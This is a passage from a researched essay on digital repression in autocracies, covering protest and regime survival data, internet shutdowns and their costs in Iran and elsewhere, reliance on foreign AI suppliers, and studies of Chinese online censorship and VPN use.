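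When digital repression rose from one year to the next, torture and political killings tended to rise too, which suggests that governments did not use surveillance and censorship as a substitute for violence. Frantz and colleagues think surveillance makes violence easier for a ruler to use, because the police can target particular people without enraging everyone else. Reports described how the Egyptian government put spyware on dissidents' phones and used it to choose whom to arrest, with at least 33 opposition figures detained since 2016. A simpler explanation is that a government that has decided on a crackdown increases digital repression and violence at the same time. Using statistical checks, Frantz and colleagues found that digital repression came first and violence followed, which favours their explanation but doesn't rule out the simpler one.

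The results on survival are much weaker. Across regimes, a one-unit increase in digital repression was associated with a yearly chance of collapse about 1.3 percentage points lower. That effect would be important if real, since the average chance was only 3.7 percent. But the estimate was not statistically significant under two other common methods, so chance could easily have produced it. Frantz and colleagues also looked at changes within each regime, which are a better guide to what happens when a ruler increases censorship, and found an effect close to zero. They describe the overall link as small and statistically insignificant.

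So digital repression may well reduce protest without making a regime last longer. This could happen if the protests it prevents are mostly ones the regime would have survived anyway.

### Why 41 collapses cannot settle it

It is also possible that digital repression prolongs regimes but the data include too few collapses to show it. Frantz and colleagues studied 41, excluding those caused by foreign invasion.

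Suppose half of all autocracies used a lot of digital repression, half used little, and it made no difference to their survival. Each collapse would then be equally likely to come from either half, like a coin toss. Out of 41 collapses, the number among heavy users would fall between 14 and 27 about 97 percent of the time. Now suppose digital repression cut the risk of collapse by a third, which is about what the comparison between regimes suggested. The expected split would be roughly 16 collapses among heavy users and 25 among the rest, well within the range that chance produces. Even if digital repression halved the risk, the expected split would be about 14 to 27, at the edge of that range. A dataset of this size could therefore fail to show an effect even if digital repression greatly helped autocracies survive.

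Protest is easier to study because it is much more common. An autocracy had a 58 percent chance of facing a protest in any given year, so the same period contains hundreds of cases.

Collapses also come in clusters. The regimes in Tunisia, Egypt and Libya all fell in 2011, but they aren't three independent tests, because each uprising encouraged others. Frightened governments may also repress more online, as Cambodia's did after 2013, which would make digital repression look less effective than it is. Comparing the years before and after the internet arrived doesn't help much. The typical dictatorship lasted about a decade before 2000 and has lasted almost 25 years since, but coups also became rarer over that period, for reasons that may be unrelated to technology.

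Individual cases are no substitute for comparing many countries. Tunisia's government had one of the highest scores for digital repression of any autocracy and was the first to fall in 2011. Belarus had one of the lowest scores, and its regime has survived repeated challenges.

### More movements, a lower success rate

Another approach is to count movements rather than regimes. *The Future of Nonviolent Resistance* (Chenoweth 2020) lists 628 mass campaigns between 1900 and 2019 that tried to remove a national leadership or win territorial independence. It counts a campaign as a success if it achieved its goal within a year of its peak. Among the campaigns that had ended, about 51 percent of the nonviolent ones succeeded, compared with 26 percent of the violent ones.

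Sixty nonviolent campaigns began between 2000 and 2009, then a record, and 96 began between 2010 and 2019. But the success rate of nonviolent campaigns, which had reached 65 percent in the 1990s and stayed above 40 percent until about 2010, then fell below 34 percent. The number of victories therefore changed much less than the number of campaigns or the success rate. More than 40 percent of 60 campaigns is at least 24 victories, and less than 34 percent of 96 is at most 32, though some of the 96 were still under way when the decade ended. These totals are only a rough guide to autocracies because they include campaigns in democracies and for independence, but the pattern of many more attempts and not many more successes fits the data on how regimes fell.

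In 2020, Chenoweth attributed this mostly to changes in the movements themselves. Average participation at a campaign's peak fell from 2.7 percent of the population in the 1990s to 1.3 percent after 2010. Campaigns relied more on marches and less on strikes, which do more economic damage. More than half had a violent fringe, up from about a third, and violence gives governments an excuse to crack down.

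Digital organising may help explain several of these changes. Chenoweth draws here on the sociologist Zeynep Tufekci, whose *Twitter and Tear Gas* (2017) is about movements that grow quickly with little organisation. Social media can bring enough people together to fill a square within days, but they may have no shared plan and nobody who can negotiate for them or get them to strike a month later. Rulers can also learn less from a big march than they used to. Chenoweth says in Harvard Magazine's *The Harvard Professor Who Quantified Democracy* (2025) that demonstrations no longer convey the same urgency now that thousands of people can gather so easily.

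This qualifies Clay Shirky's argument that cheap messaging would reduce the advantage of disciplined organisations. It seems to have reduced their advantage in bringing people together, but much less in what comes afterwards. *Protest and Change in an Undemocratic Moment*, from the University of California research institute IGCC, describes how people who agree only on what they oppose can give the military or another more hierarchical group an opportunity to take power. In Madagascar in 2025, young people protested against their president, and the military then removed him in a coup.

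However, social media can't have started the decline in success, although it might have made it worse. *Updating nonviolent campaigns*, which introduced a dataset covering 1945 to 2013, dates the decline from 2001, before Facebook or Twitter existed.

Rulers may also have become better at defeating protest movements. In 2020 Chenoweth thought governments were probably learning to infiltrate movements and provoke them into violence, but found little historical support for the idea that regimes had simply become tougher. Observers had considered Omar al-Bashir's government in Sudan immovable, for example, until protesters helped bring it down in 2019. Chenoweth was also sceptical that a less active United States was to blame, since it had often supported dictators and foreign backers rarely decided the outcome.

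By 2025, according to Harvard Magazine, Chenoweth was giving more weight to a fall in defections, especially by security forces. In Serbia in 2000, police ignored an order to fire on demonstrators, and some later said they thought they had seen a friend or cousin in the crowd. Governments have since purged officers of doubtful loyalty and trained the rest to resist such feelings, and some have brought in outsiders. In Bahrain, protesters mobilised more than 3.5 percent of the population, which had almost always been enough to win elsewhere, but they lost to a monarchy backed by Saudi troops.

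Another possible explanation is that phones make movements easier to start, so people start more movements with poor prospects. Average size and average success would then both fall, even if no particular movement was weaker than it would have been in 1990. Chenoweth considered whether the decline was a statistical effect of this general sort and rejected the idea because armed campaigns had also become less successful while becoming rarer. That argument is reasonable but not decisive, because armed groups lost their superpower sponsors at the end of the Cold War and may be failing for a different reason.

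In *Does Nonviolent Action Still Work?*, Maksimovic and Raqib (2026), who both work with activists, argue that judging a movement by whether one leader falls in one round of protest misses real gains. Under the one-year rule, even India's struggle for independence counts as only a partial success. But they agree with much of the diagnosis, and accuse recent movements of "mistaking visibility for leverage".

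### Bangladesh, Nepal, Hungary and Iran

Several governments have fallen to young protesters with phones since 2024, and commentators sometimes cite these cases as a revival of liberation technology. The cases count against the pessimists' claim that digital control makes autocracies secure only if the governments were autocracies and had that control. Many recent protests took place outside autocracies. Carnegie Endowment's *Global Protest Tracker* recorded over 107 significant antigovernment protests in the year to September 2026, of which only about 17 were in countries rated "not free".

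Bangladesh is the clearest counterexample. Geddes and colleagues' dataset, extended to 2017, classes the country as an autocracy from 2014, and it was in the most digitally repressive fifth of the regimes that Frantz and colleagues ranked. Its government still fell in 2024. *The Disruptive Politics of AI* (Feldstein and Joshi 2026) describes how young protesters used smartphones and social media to turn anger about nepotism and self-dealing into mass protest. The government's violence probably did as much to fuel the protests. *Why Gen-Z Is Rising* (Chenoweth and Cebul 2026) describes how the authorities killed hundreds of people in July, outrage grew, and Prime Minister Sheikh Hasina fled to India in August. In January 2026 the provisional government was preparing for elections and a referendum on constitutional changes.

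Nepal's government fell even faster, in September 2025, shortly after it had banned the main social media platforms. Technology played an unusually visible part. Pictures of politicians' children showing off luxury gifts had spread online and enraged people in a country where about a fifth of the young were unemployed. After the government fell, activists used Discord, a chat platform, to choose an interim government, which shows that online networks can sometimes make decisions as well as gather crowds. But arson and rioting also decided the outcome. Rioters overtook a peaceful march, and dozens of people died the next day as a crowd burned down parliament and the homes of leading politicians. Between 2000 and 2017, the regime dataset counts Nepal as an autocracy only from 2002 to 2006. By that standard, protesters overthrew an unpopular elected government, so the case is weak evidence about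 how secure dictators are.

Hungary is harder to classify. Viktor Orbán's government had spent years weakening the country's democratic institutions before it lost the 2026 election. In 2020 Chenoweth named Hungary, alongside Egypt and Turkey, as an authoritarian country, but the regime dataset does not count it among the autocracies of 2000 to 2017. Orbán's defeat suggests that Hungary was not an autocracy, since voters could still remove him. But a ruler can rig the rules and still lose, and elections have ended many autocracies, so the defeat does not prove it. Feldstein and Joshi credit the exposure of official corruption and new channels of communication outside the state-controlled media with helping to turn voters against him. This supports the information claim, but the information had this effect because Hungary still held an election in which votes counted, which most autocracies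 do not.

Iran has been an autocracy since 1979 by any definition, and Larry Diamond once predicted that the internet would eventually bring down its regime. Conditions for that looked favourable in January 2026. *The Limits of Authoritarian AI* (Anastasopoulos and Lian, 2026) reports that millions of people protested across all 31 provinces, in the largest demonstrations since the revolution. After the protests of 2022, the government had installed AI-driven street cameras to catch women who broke the dress code. Women kept defying the code, and the cameras did not prevent the uprising. The government also shut down the internet, which did some damage to the economy.

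Anastasopoulos and Lian argue that extreme violence saved the regime. Its forces used live ammunition, foreign Shia militias joined in, and the death toll "may have exceeded thirty thousand". That figure is uncertain, but even a much lower one would far exceed the hundreds killed in Bangladesh, where the massacre helped to bring the government down. Both countries had heavy digital repression and large crowds with phones. The outcomes probably differed because of how many people the authorities were willing to kill and whether they could find enough armed men, including foreigners, to do it.

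## Did rulers have to choose between economic growth and political control?

Most rulers did not have to choose between growth and control in ordinary times. They allowed commercial uses of the internet and restricted uses that helped their opponents. They still face the choice in a crisis, because silencing everyone at once also means cutting off much of the economy. AI will probably ease this trade-off domestically, but it leaves most autocracies dependent on foreign suppliers who can withdraw their systems.

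### The premise that failed

Written out in full, the openness dilemma that George Shultz described in 1986 has three premises:

1. An economy needs open networks to grow.
2. Open networks spread dissent.
3. A ruler cannot have the economic benefits of a network without the dissent.

If all three are true, the ruler loses either way. Optimists usually stated the first two and took the third for granted.

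Both stated premises have some truth to them. Businesses do need networks, as the losses from internet shutdowns show, and phones and social media did bring out more protesters in several countries. But the unstated premise failed, and China provides the clearest evidence.

China blocked many foreign websites. Blocking alone might have proved Shultz right, since it would have left Chinese businesses without search engines, online shops or an easy way to reach customers. But the Communist Party also nurtured Baidu, Weibo, WeChat and Alibaba as domestic replacements after companies such as Google resisted mass censorship (Feldstein, *How the Dictator's Digital Dilemma Constrains Leaders' Choices*). Chinese law holds these companies responsible for what their users post. They risk a fine or the loss of their licence if they leave banned material up, so they employ censors at their own expense.

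Domestic platforms keep the economy running behind the filter. A shopkeeper in Chengdu can take orders and payments by phone without a politically free internet. The filter also protects these platforms from foreign competitors, so the platforms have another reason to obey the government.

Some political risk remained. Weibo spread protests between Chinese cities even while censoring posts about them. But Feldstein points out that limited online discussion also helps the party, because it lets people vent and shows the authorities where trouble is starting.

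China may also have lost some growth because of its controls. Scientists and programmers who can't reach foreign websites lose time, for example. Nobody knows how fast an uncensored China would have grown, so its boom shows only that an economy can grow fast under strict control.

### Countries that could not copy China

Feldstein calls the problem the dictator's "digital dilemma". He considers China an outlier, because few countries have a market or a technology industry large enough to support a separate internet, and other governments had to find other methods. Ethiopia kept its telecommunications company state-owned, so the government could slow or limit access when it wanted to. Cameroon's president, Paul Biya, cut off internet access in the English-speaking regions, where there was unrest, but left his supporters elsewhere connected. Thailand blocks websites and prosecutes critics but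 has stopped short of shutting down the internet, which would damage an economy that relies on it and alienate the middle class. Some governments leave the network fairly open to avoid scaring off investors, then use trolls to harass opponents and drown out criticism.

Kerr (2023), in *Political and Economic Tradeoffs*, describes models that try to explain such differences, in which a ruler chooses how tightly to restrict the internet. Tighter controls reduce the risk of revolt, but they cost money, deter investment and damage reputation, so the ruler stops tightening when the harm from going further would outweigh the benefit. Restrictions should therefore increase if rulers become more afraid of the internet or if control becomes cheaper. Kerr thinks both happened in the 2010s. Dmitry Medvedev toured Silicon Valley as Russia's president in 2010, but by 2014 his successor, Vladimir Putin,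 was calling the internet a "CIA project". Affordable censorship and surveillance systems were also coming onto the world market. Kerr warns that the models assume a single rational decision-maker, whereas real governments also copy their neighbours and are affected by their earlier choices.

In these models the trade-off is a matter of degree, so its size matters, but researchers have found it hard to measure. Rød and Weidmann found that internet use rose after autocracies tightened press censorship, but this is not evidence about lost growth. The effect of censorship on growth is hard to isolate because censorship usually tightens gradually, while much else changes. Shutdowns are easier to study because they start and end at known times and affect known places (Rydzak, Karanja and Opiyo 2020, *Dissent Does Not Die in Darkness*).

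### The price of switching the internet off

Governments and armed forces are cutting off the internet more often. *Rising repression meets global resistance* (Rosson and Anthonio, 2026) counted at least 313 shutdowns in 52 countries in 2025, up from 304 in 2024 and the most since the digital rights group Access Now began tracking them in 2016. Armed conflict led to 125 of them and protests to 64. Some happened outside autocracies, including 65 in India. The count includes blocks on individual platforms as well as full blackouts, and a week-long shutdown counts the same as one that lasts a year. When the Internet Society (2026), a nonprofit, ranked countries by days under shutdown between 2019 and 2025, China came first because of one very long case.

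Iran shut down the internet twice in 2026, from 8 to 25 January during the uprising and from about 1 March to 26 May during and after a war with the United States and Israel. According to *A Multi-Perspective Study of the Internet Shutdown in Iran* (2026), the second shutdown lasted 86 days, the country's longest on record. Some monitors missed both shutdowns because Iran kept announcing its network addresses to the rest of the world while silently discarding the traffic sent to them.

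Afshin Kolahi, a member of Iran's Chamber of Commerce, put the direct cost of the shutdown at $30 million to $40 million a day. OPB's *Iranians are back online after a monthslong shutdown but face heavy restrictions* (2026) reports that indirect losses were probably twice as high. But ASL19 (2026), a digital rights group that works on Iran, quotes Kolahi as saying that indirect losses were about equal to the direct ones, which makes the total $70 million to $80 million a day. The broadcaster RFE/RL reports that Kolahi compared the daily loss to four bridges at around $20 million each, which is consistent with that total.

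These figures imply a loss of $6 billion to $7 billion over 86 days. If Iran's economy produces very roughly $400 billion a year, that is 1 to 2 percent of annual output. A loss of that size is painful, but probably not enough on its own to make a frightened government give way.

Other estimates are similar. Iran's communications minister, Sattar Hashemi, estimated that the core of the digital economy lost $35 million a day. bne IntelliNews' *Iran's digital economy loses up to IRR7 quadrillion in 70 days* (2026) reports a range from the Iran Blockchain Association that works out at $24 million to $55 million a day. However, ASL19 notes that it is unclear how the ministry calculated its number, and others may have repeated it. Air strikes, inflation and an American blockade of Iran's ports were also hurting businesses at the time.

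Worldwide figures are rougher still. Context's *From Iran to Uganda, internet shutdowns batter economies* (2026) cites an estimate that 28 blackouts in 2025 cost $19.7 billion. The estimate comes from Top10VPN, a website that reviews tools for evading such blocks. Such estimates usually multiply the part of a country's output that depends on the internet by the length of the shutdown. This method counts postponed purchases as lost. It also leaves out the harm from investors staying away for years afterwards, which the Internet Society considers far greater.

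Iran has spent decades building a domestic network, but many of its businesses never moved to domestic platforms. *Why Iran can’t afford to shut down the internet forever* reports that an estimated 83 percent of the country's online businesses sell through social media such as Instagram, WhatsApp and Telegram. The government blocked all three during the unrest of 2022 and 2023. Blocks on Instagram and other disruptions over the next 17 months cost about $1.6 billion.

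Some governments have tried to reduce the economic cost of shutdowns by cutting off only certain users. Rydzak and colleagues describe how Ethiopia moved from complete shutdowns to cutting only mobile data, which affects ordinary people most and spares many businesses with fixed lines. Iran has gone further, and *The price of access* describes a tiered system there in which most people get an expensive, unstable connection while selected users get a better one. This resembles Evgeny Morozov's forecast that a banker and an activist would one day have different access to the internet.

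Satellite internet could make such arrangements much harder to maintain. In September 2026 an Iranian deputy minister, Mohammad Hafez Hakami, said that if the satellite service Starlink spread widely, the state would have to cut off electricity in a crisis rather than the internet. *Iran Digital Pulse, September 2026* (Digital Impact Lab, 2026) calls this statement unusually direct. Such a blackout would cost far more than $80 million a day. But governments are also trying to keep control of satellite access. Rosson and Anthonio recorded 14 shutdowns of satellite internet in 2025, up from four in 2024.

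### Do shutdowns stop protests?

A government might accept these losses and still fail to stop protests. Before dawn on 28 January 2011, after three days of unrest, Hosni Mubarak's government cut off Egypt's internet and mobile phones. Protests in Cairo had stayed around Tahrir Square, but now they spread across the city. By six in the evening the police had lost control and the army had replaced them, and two weeks later Mubarak resigned.

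Hassanpour (2017) argues in *Decentralization of Revolutionary Unrest* that the shutdown helped spread the protests. As CBS News explains the argument, people without news had to go outside to check on their families and find out what was happening. The blackout also alerted people who had been ignoring the protests. In Granovetter's terms, someone who went out for news might find enough protesters in their own street to meet their threshold for joining. The police then had to deal with many crowds.

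But 28 January was also a Friday, and organisers had already called for large demonstrations after midday prayers. The protests might have spread that day even if the phones had worked.

Stronger evidence from Myanmar points the other way. Six weeks after the 2021 coup, the military blocked mobile data nationwide. In *Technology of liberation or control*, Fertig compared townships that had good mobile coverage with those without it, since a shutdown should matter most where more people were online. Daily Facebook posts fell by more than half and protests by about a quarter. For every additional 10,000 people with coverage in a township, protests fell by a further 8 to 9 percent. There was no such effect on armed clashes or attacks on civilians. Soldiers were also killing protesters in the cities in those weeks, so fear may explain part of the fall in protests if soldiers were most brutal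 in the best-connected places.

Later shutdowns in Myanmar still reduced Facebook activity but had no significant effect on protest. Fertig thinks this is because people had become afraid to discuss politics online, so there was less organising for a shutdown to interrupt.

Rydzak and colleagues looked at African internet shutdowns between 2017 and 2019 and saw no clear effect on protests in either direction. When people had already been protesting for some time, they usually carried on, and sometimes protests increased. The researchers compared cases rather than running a statistical test. Governments also tend to cut the internet when they expect trouble, so the shutdown may not be the cause when protests grow afterward.

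Offline organisation may explain some of the differences. The Sudanese Professionals Association, a collective of 17 unions, helped coordinate protests in Sudan's capital, and the wider movement outlasted a 68-day block on social media. The army removed Omar al-Bashir about six weeks after the block ended. Shutdowns probably do the most damage to movements that lack offline organisation.

### Using AI without connecting people

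Much of the internet's economic value came from connecting people, so a ruler who wanted the growth had to accept some of the connections. But a factory can use AI to inspect parts, and a bank can use it to assess loans, without letting employees contact strangers in other cities. People usually use language models through a company's service, and the government can license that company and hold it liable, as China does with its platforms.

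AI might also reduce the economic damage from internet shutdowns. If capable models run on servers inside the country, businesses can keep using them over a domestic network while the international connection is down. In Iran, this would have helped a software company that needed code written, but not a shop that sold through Instagram.

The economic uses of AI are not completely separate from the political ones. A model that helps an engineer can also answer the engineer's questions about politics unless someone prevents it. AI agents, which carry out tasks on their own, often need foreign websites and software. Still, answers that a model gives people in private do not show them how many others are angry.

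### Renting AI from abroad

*Dictators Want to Automate Their Henchmen. Good Luck!* (Gunitsky, 2026) points out that most autocracies cannot build the most advanced AI and will have to rent it. A supplier can withdraw access to a model within hours, whereas a government that buys a foreign router keeps it even if relations with the seller's country go bad. The United Arab Emirates wants AI agents to take over half of its federal government's operations within two years. Its flagship data centre in Abu Dhabi will be part of this effort, but two American companies, OpenAI and Oracle, will operate it under American law.

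In June 2026 the United States showed what could go wrong. Three days after Anthropic released its Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models, the Commerce Department barred the company from giving any foreign national access to them without a licence. The government had learned of a way around Fable's safeguards against misuse in hacking. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access*, the order gave no specific details of the security concern. Anthropic could not check its customers' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. The controls ended on 30 June and access returned the next day, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026).

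The order's legal basis should worry governments that rent AI. According to the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the order treated remote access to a model as an export, although the Commerce Department had advised since 2009 that remote use of cloud software was not one. The order relied partly on rules about military intelligence in countries such as China and Russia, but it applied to foreigners from every country, so good relations with Washington offered no protection. A customer with employees in Canada is challenging the order in court.

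However, the suspension lasted less than three weeks, and Anthropic's other models remained available. The harm from losing a model depends on how much better it is than the best substitute. The report behind the order described software flaws that Fable had identified. Anthropic tested weaker models, including China's Kimi K2.7, and found that they could identify the same flaws. Chinese companies also release open-weight models, which no supplier can take back once a government has downloaded them.

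China itself is in a stronger position than other autocracies, because private companies such as DeepSeek and Baidu build advanced models there. But it has much less computing power for AI than the United States, because American export controls restrict its access to the best chips and its own factories make too few. This shortage will matter more as AI does more of the work, since every additional AI agent needs computing power. Countries that turn to China for AI may find that it has little to spare and makes political demands of its own.

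Some rulers may even prefer foreign suppliers, because foreign engineers have little prospect of seizing power themselves. Gunitsky notes that rulers have long used foreign guards to protect against coups, and that Abu Dhabi's crown prince paid half a billion dollars in 2011 for a foreign battalion to put down internal revolts.

Dependence on foreign AI gives rulers a choice like the one Shultz described, between slower growth and less security, but the threat now comes from a foreign government instead of their own citizens. The June order did not require anyone to hold elections or release prisoners. The United States could attach such conditions to AI in future, but it could also ask for oil, military bases or help against China, which would constrain the ruler without making anyone else freer.

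### What growth and adoption would show

The case that AI frees rulers from choosing between growth and control starts with China's success in separating commerce from politics on the internet. Commercial uses of AI should be easier to separate from political ones, because many of them don't connect people to each other. Most work also doesn't require the best model, and a government can run a slightly older one on its own machines.

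However, a small disadvantage in AI could grow in a way that one in online shopping did not. If the best systems speed up research, including research on AI, a country without them may fall farther behind every year. Its ruler would then face something close to Shultz's original choice, but over advanced models rather than photocopiers.

If AI frees rulers from this choice, businesses in tightly controlled autocracies should adopt it about as fast as businesses in freer countries with similar incomes. Their productivity should also keep up, even where they use only domestic or open-weight models. If AI doesn't free rulers, productivity should depend increasingly on access to the best chips and models, and the gap with freer countries should widen each year. Measurements from individual firms would be more convincing than official growth figures, which autocrats have reason to inflate. The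 June suspension is little help because it was brief and affected every country. A longer suspension that affected only some countries would allow a better test, because researchers could compare firms that lost a model with similar firms that kept it.

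## How does online censorship work, and when does it fail?

Online censorship works mainly by making political information a little harder to reach than everything else. Most people don't look hard for it, so even an incomplete filter keeps them uninformed. Censorship tends to fail when a government suddenly blocks something people already use, or when an emergency gives them a reason to look for blocked information. Most of the evidence comes from China, whose government let online commerce grow while restricting political content.

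### Fear, friction and flooding

*Fear, Friction, and Flooding* (Roberts 2014) sorts the methods of online censorship into three kinds. Margaret Roberts, a political scientist, later defined them for the USCC, a commission that advises the US Congress on China. Fear is censorship that threatens punishment, such as prison for a blogger. Friction makes information harder to find or share, usually by requiring more time and effort. Flooding distracts people from information or dilutes it with other material.

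Fear has a drawback for the ruler, because threats reveal that there is something to hide. By contrast, Roberts explains in an interview with Farrell, *China is weaponizing online distraction*, that friction and flooding redirect people without making it obvious that censorship has affected them. Someone who gives up on a page that won't load may blame the connection. Tech Policy Press' *How Cyberattacks Became a Censorship Tool* describes an example from Venezuela, where attackers overload news websites with traffic until the sites go offline. Most readers don't wait or ask why, and it is hard to prove who was responsible.

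The best-known source of friction is China's Great Firewall, which blocks foreign websites such as Facebook, YouTube and the New York Times. Anyone can get around it with a virtual private network (VPN), a service that routes a user's traffic through a computer abroad. *The Impact of Media Censorship* (Chen and Yang 2018) reports that VPNs were free or cost up to $25 a month, and that no Chinese law explicitly regulated their use when the study began in 2015. Yet only about 5 percent of urban residents were bypassing the firewall that year.

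In her book *Censored*, Roberts argues that these holes help the government. They let through exporters, scientists and foreign companies, who would have good reason to complain if they were cut off. The wall still stops most other people, who are unlikely to pay or search for news they don't miss. This is another way China avoided choosing between growth and control. The government can disrupt VPNs when it wants to, and it shuts off some of the cheaper ones during the national legislature's annual meeting in March.

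### What Chinese censors delete

Websites in China have their own censors for what people inside the country write, which the firewall does not control. These censors usually remove offending posts within a day. King, Pan and Roberts (2013), in *How Censorship in China Allows Government Criticism but Silences Collective Expression*, built a system that downloaded posts before the censors reached them, then checked which had disappeared. They collected 11.4 million posts from 1,382 websites, starting with 85 topics over the first half of 2011. Censors had deleted about 13 percent.

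Censors deleted 24 percent of posts on the topics the researchers had rated most politically sensitive, and 16 or 17 percent of posts on other topics. We would expect a much larger gap if the censors' main aim was to silence criticism.

Deletion depended more on whether people were discussing an event that might bring a crowd together. King and colleagues found 87 sudden bursts of posts and traced each to an event. They then compared the percentage of posts deleted during each burst with the percentage deleted on the same topic at other times. On average, the percentage was 27 points higher during bursts about protests and other events with "collective action potential", 1 point lower during bursts about government policies, and 4 points lower during bursts about other news.

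These events did not have to involve opposition to the government. After the Fukushima nuclear accident in 2011, a false rumour that iodised salt protected against radiation set off a rush to buy salt, and censors deleted many of the posts about it. A local website in Wenzhou removed posts supporting an environmental campaigner, probably because he had a record of organising people, even though the central government also supported him. Censors tolerated posts on other subjects, except for pornography and criticism of the censors, which they deleted heavily.

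The censors seem to have tried to remove everything about an event, including both calls to protest and praise for how the authorities handled it. This rule is also easier to follow, since a censor can more reliably tell whether a post is about a riot than whether it might start one.

This first study could not detect posts that automatic filters had stopped before publication. King, Pan and Roberts (2014) addressed this problem with an experiment, described in *Reverse-engineering censorship in China*. Between April and July 2013, they wrote 1,200 posts and submitted them to 100 social media sites across China. Some posts were about current collective action events, such as a village protest over land taken for a golf course. Others were about unrelated news, such as fines for driving through yellow lights. For each event, some posts supported the government and others criticised it, and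 the researchers randomly assigned the posts to accounts.

Writing about a collective action event raised the chance of censorship by roughly 20 to 40 percentage points, depending on the event. Whether a post supported or criticised the government made no clear difference, even when it named particular leaders. (Criticism can be useful to the leadership, because it reveals which local officials are making people angry.)

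The experiment also showed that censorship depended heavily on human readers. Automatic filters held back 40 percent of the posts for review, but they relied on keywords and were bad at finding posts about protests. If anything, they held back slightly more posts that favoured the government. People then corrected the filters' mistakes. King and colleagues also set up their own social media site, closed to the public, and asked the software company's support staff how to keep it within the rules. They found that websites could choose among many methods of censorship.

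The finding that China tolerates criticism has several limits. Both studies measured what happened to posts, so they left out arrests and the posts people were too afraid to write. The first study also left out short-message services such as Weibo, where enough posts about protests and strikes survived to help unrest spread between cities. Professional journalists had less freedom than ordinary users. Chen and Yang cite a report that official corruption and health and safety were among the most heavily censored topics in 2016.

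In 2019 the political scientists Dimitar Gueorguiev and Edmund Malesky raised a different objection. They argued that some of the surviving criticism was about policies on which the government had invited comments, so censors may have been less tolerant of unsolicited criticism. The rules also became harsher soon after the experiment. In September 2013, China's highest court and prosecutors' office announced that a false, defamatory post could bring up to three years in prison if users shared it 500 times.

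There is good evidence that, between 2011 and 2013, Chinese censors gave priority to suppressing collective action and ordinary users could get away with a lot of criticism. That evidence is a much weaker guide to what users can say now.

### Posts that officials write

The best evidence on flooding comes from a 2014 leak, in which an anonymous blogger released two years of emails from the propaganda office of Zhanggong, a district of about 470,000 people in south-eastern China. In *How the Chinese Government Fabricates Social Media Posts for Strategic Distraction*, King, Pan and Roberts (2017) extracted from the emails 43,757 posts that people had written on the government's instructions while posing as ordinary citizens.

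Many Chinese people call such writers the "50-cent party", after the sum they supposedly earn per post. Almost all the Zhanggong posts came from government offices, including the tax and sports bureaus, and there was no sign that the writers were paid by the post. About 80 percent of the posts were cheerleading, such as patriotic slogans and tributes to revolutionary martyrs. Hardly any argued with anyone, although journalists and academics had generally believed that such writers spent their time arguing with the government's critics.

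Changing the subject may work better than arguing, because an argument keeps people talking about the original complaint. The timing of the posts fits this explanation. After deadly riots in Shanshan, in the Xinjiang region of western China, the Zhanggong office sent an alert at 5:30 p.m. By 8 p.m. it was reporting hundreds of new posts on subjects such as local economic development and President Xi Jinping's "China Dream".

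King and colleagues estimate that officials across China wrote about 448 million such posts in 2013. Roughly half appeared on government websites, and the rest made up one in every 178 posts on commercial social media. Few people would notice these if officials spread them evenly over the year, but a burst on the day of a riot could have more effect. The researchers could not measure whether the posts distracted anyone.

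The total is also uncertain because it extrapolates, with some adjustments, from the number of posts per internet user in one district to the whole country. The finding about content is firmer. In a random sample of 100 other counties, King and colleagues found a similar mix of posts from accounts they had identified as probably belonging to officials. When they privately asked the owners of such accounts whether they had experience of guiding public opinion online, 59 percent of those who replied said yes. Among writers known from the leak, 57 percent said yes, compared with 19 percent of other users.

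### Free access that few people used

If friction keeps people uninformed, they should learn more when it is removed. Yuyu Chen and David Yang tested this with students at two universities in Beijing. They recruited 1,807 students in November 2015, set aside the 331 who already used a VPN, and gave a random two-thirds of the rest free access to a good VPN for 18 months. They could then see which foreign websites these students visited.

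Of the students who received only the VPN, 55 percent activated it, while 86 percent of those who won a free video streaming account activated the account. Fewer than 5 percent of regular VPN users visited foreign news sites more than twice a week. The average user spent 79 minutes a day on foreign websites, but mostly on non-news sites such as Google and YouTube.

A random two-thirds of the students also received four months of encouragement to read foreign news. For the first two months they received a newsletter about blocked news sites and their coverage, which had little effect. They then received four quizzes, each offering $2.50 for a correct answer that they could find on the front page of the New York Times's Chinese edition. Students who had activated the VPN service began to read the site, for an average of 5.6 minutes a week.

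The encouraged students kept reading after the prizes stopped. In the week the Panama Papers news broke, they spent more than twice their usual time on the site. When the free service ended, 23 percent of them paid to renew it. Small prizes would probably not have overcome a serious fear of punishment, so Chen and Yang think fear was not the main obstacle. More likely, students had underestimated how much they would learn from foreign news. Yang told the American Economic Association that "we need to tell people where to look."

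Reading foreign news changed what the students believed. By April 2017, those with both a VPN and encouragement rated their trust in the central government about 1.6 points lower on a ten-point scale than students who had not been exposed to it. They expected China's economy to grow more slowly that year and were more likely to think that its political system needed fundamental change. Among the other students, 21 percent planned on graduate school abroad, and the share was 13.5 percentage points higher among those with a VPN and encouragement. But they were no more likely to report taking part in protests.

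Their beliefs did not always become more accurate. They ended up too pessimistic about the Chinese stock market and too optimistic about American growth.

These were mostly elite students, who may be more curious than other citizens but also have more to gain from the system. About a quarter dropped out before the final survey, though at similar rates in every group. Information spread slowly. When a student who read foreign news knew about a censored event, a roommate was 12.7 percentage points more likely to know about it. In a simulation based on these results, giving many more students a VPN did not inform the student population as a whole. Giving every student both a VPN and encouragement did, because enough of them then read foreign news to tell the others.

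People who get past censorship for entertainment may even become more content with their government. Distance and the landscape kept West German television out of the Dresden district and parts of the north-east, as Good Authority's *How did West German TV affect East German protests?* explains. In *Opium for the Masses*, Kern and Hainmueller (2009) used this difference in reception and formerly secret surveys to study East Germans' opinions. Viewers were happier with their lives and supported the regime more than people who could not receive the broadcasts, apparently because they watched mainly for entertainment. Evgeny Morozov later used this research to argue against the information claim.

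The study assumes that people around Dresden were otherwise similar to other East Germans. They might also have resented missing programmes that most of the country could watch. But the broadcasts do not seem to have helped much in 1989 either. According to The Monkey Cage's *Did Western Broadcasting Help Spur the East German Revolution?* (2011), Holger Kern tested whether West German news reports helped that autumn's protests spread and argued that they had not.

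The Beijing students became less supportive of their government and the East German viewers more supportive. These results are compatible because the students read the news, while the viewers mostly watched entertainment.

### Sudden blocks and urgent news

Censorship can also fail when a government blocks a site that people use for entertainment. China blocked Instagram in September 2014, as protests were breaking out in Hong Kong. *How Sudden Censorship Can Increase Access to Information* (Hobbs and Roberts, 2018) found that millions of people in mainland China got VPNs in response. Most had just been using Instagram to share and look at pictures. But a VPN opens every blocked site, and the new users soon joined Twitter and Facebook. They also began reading blocked political pages on Wikipedia, following Chinese activists and discussing the protests in Hong Kong.

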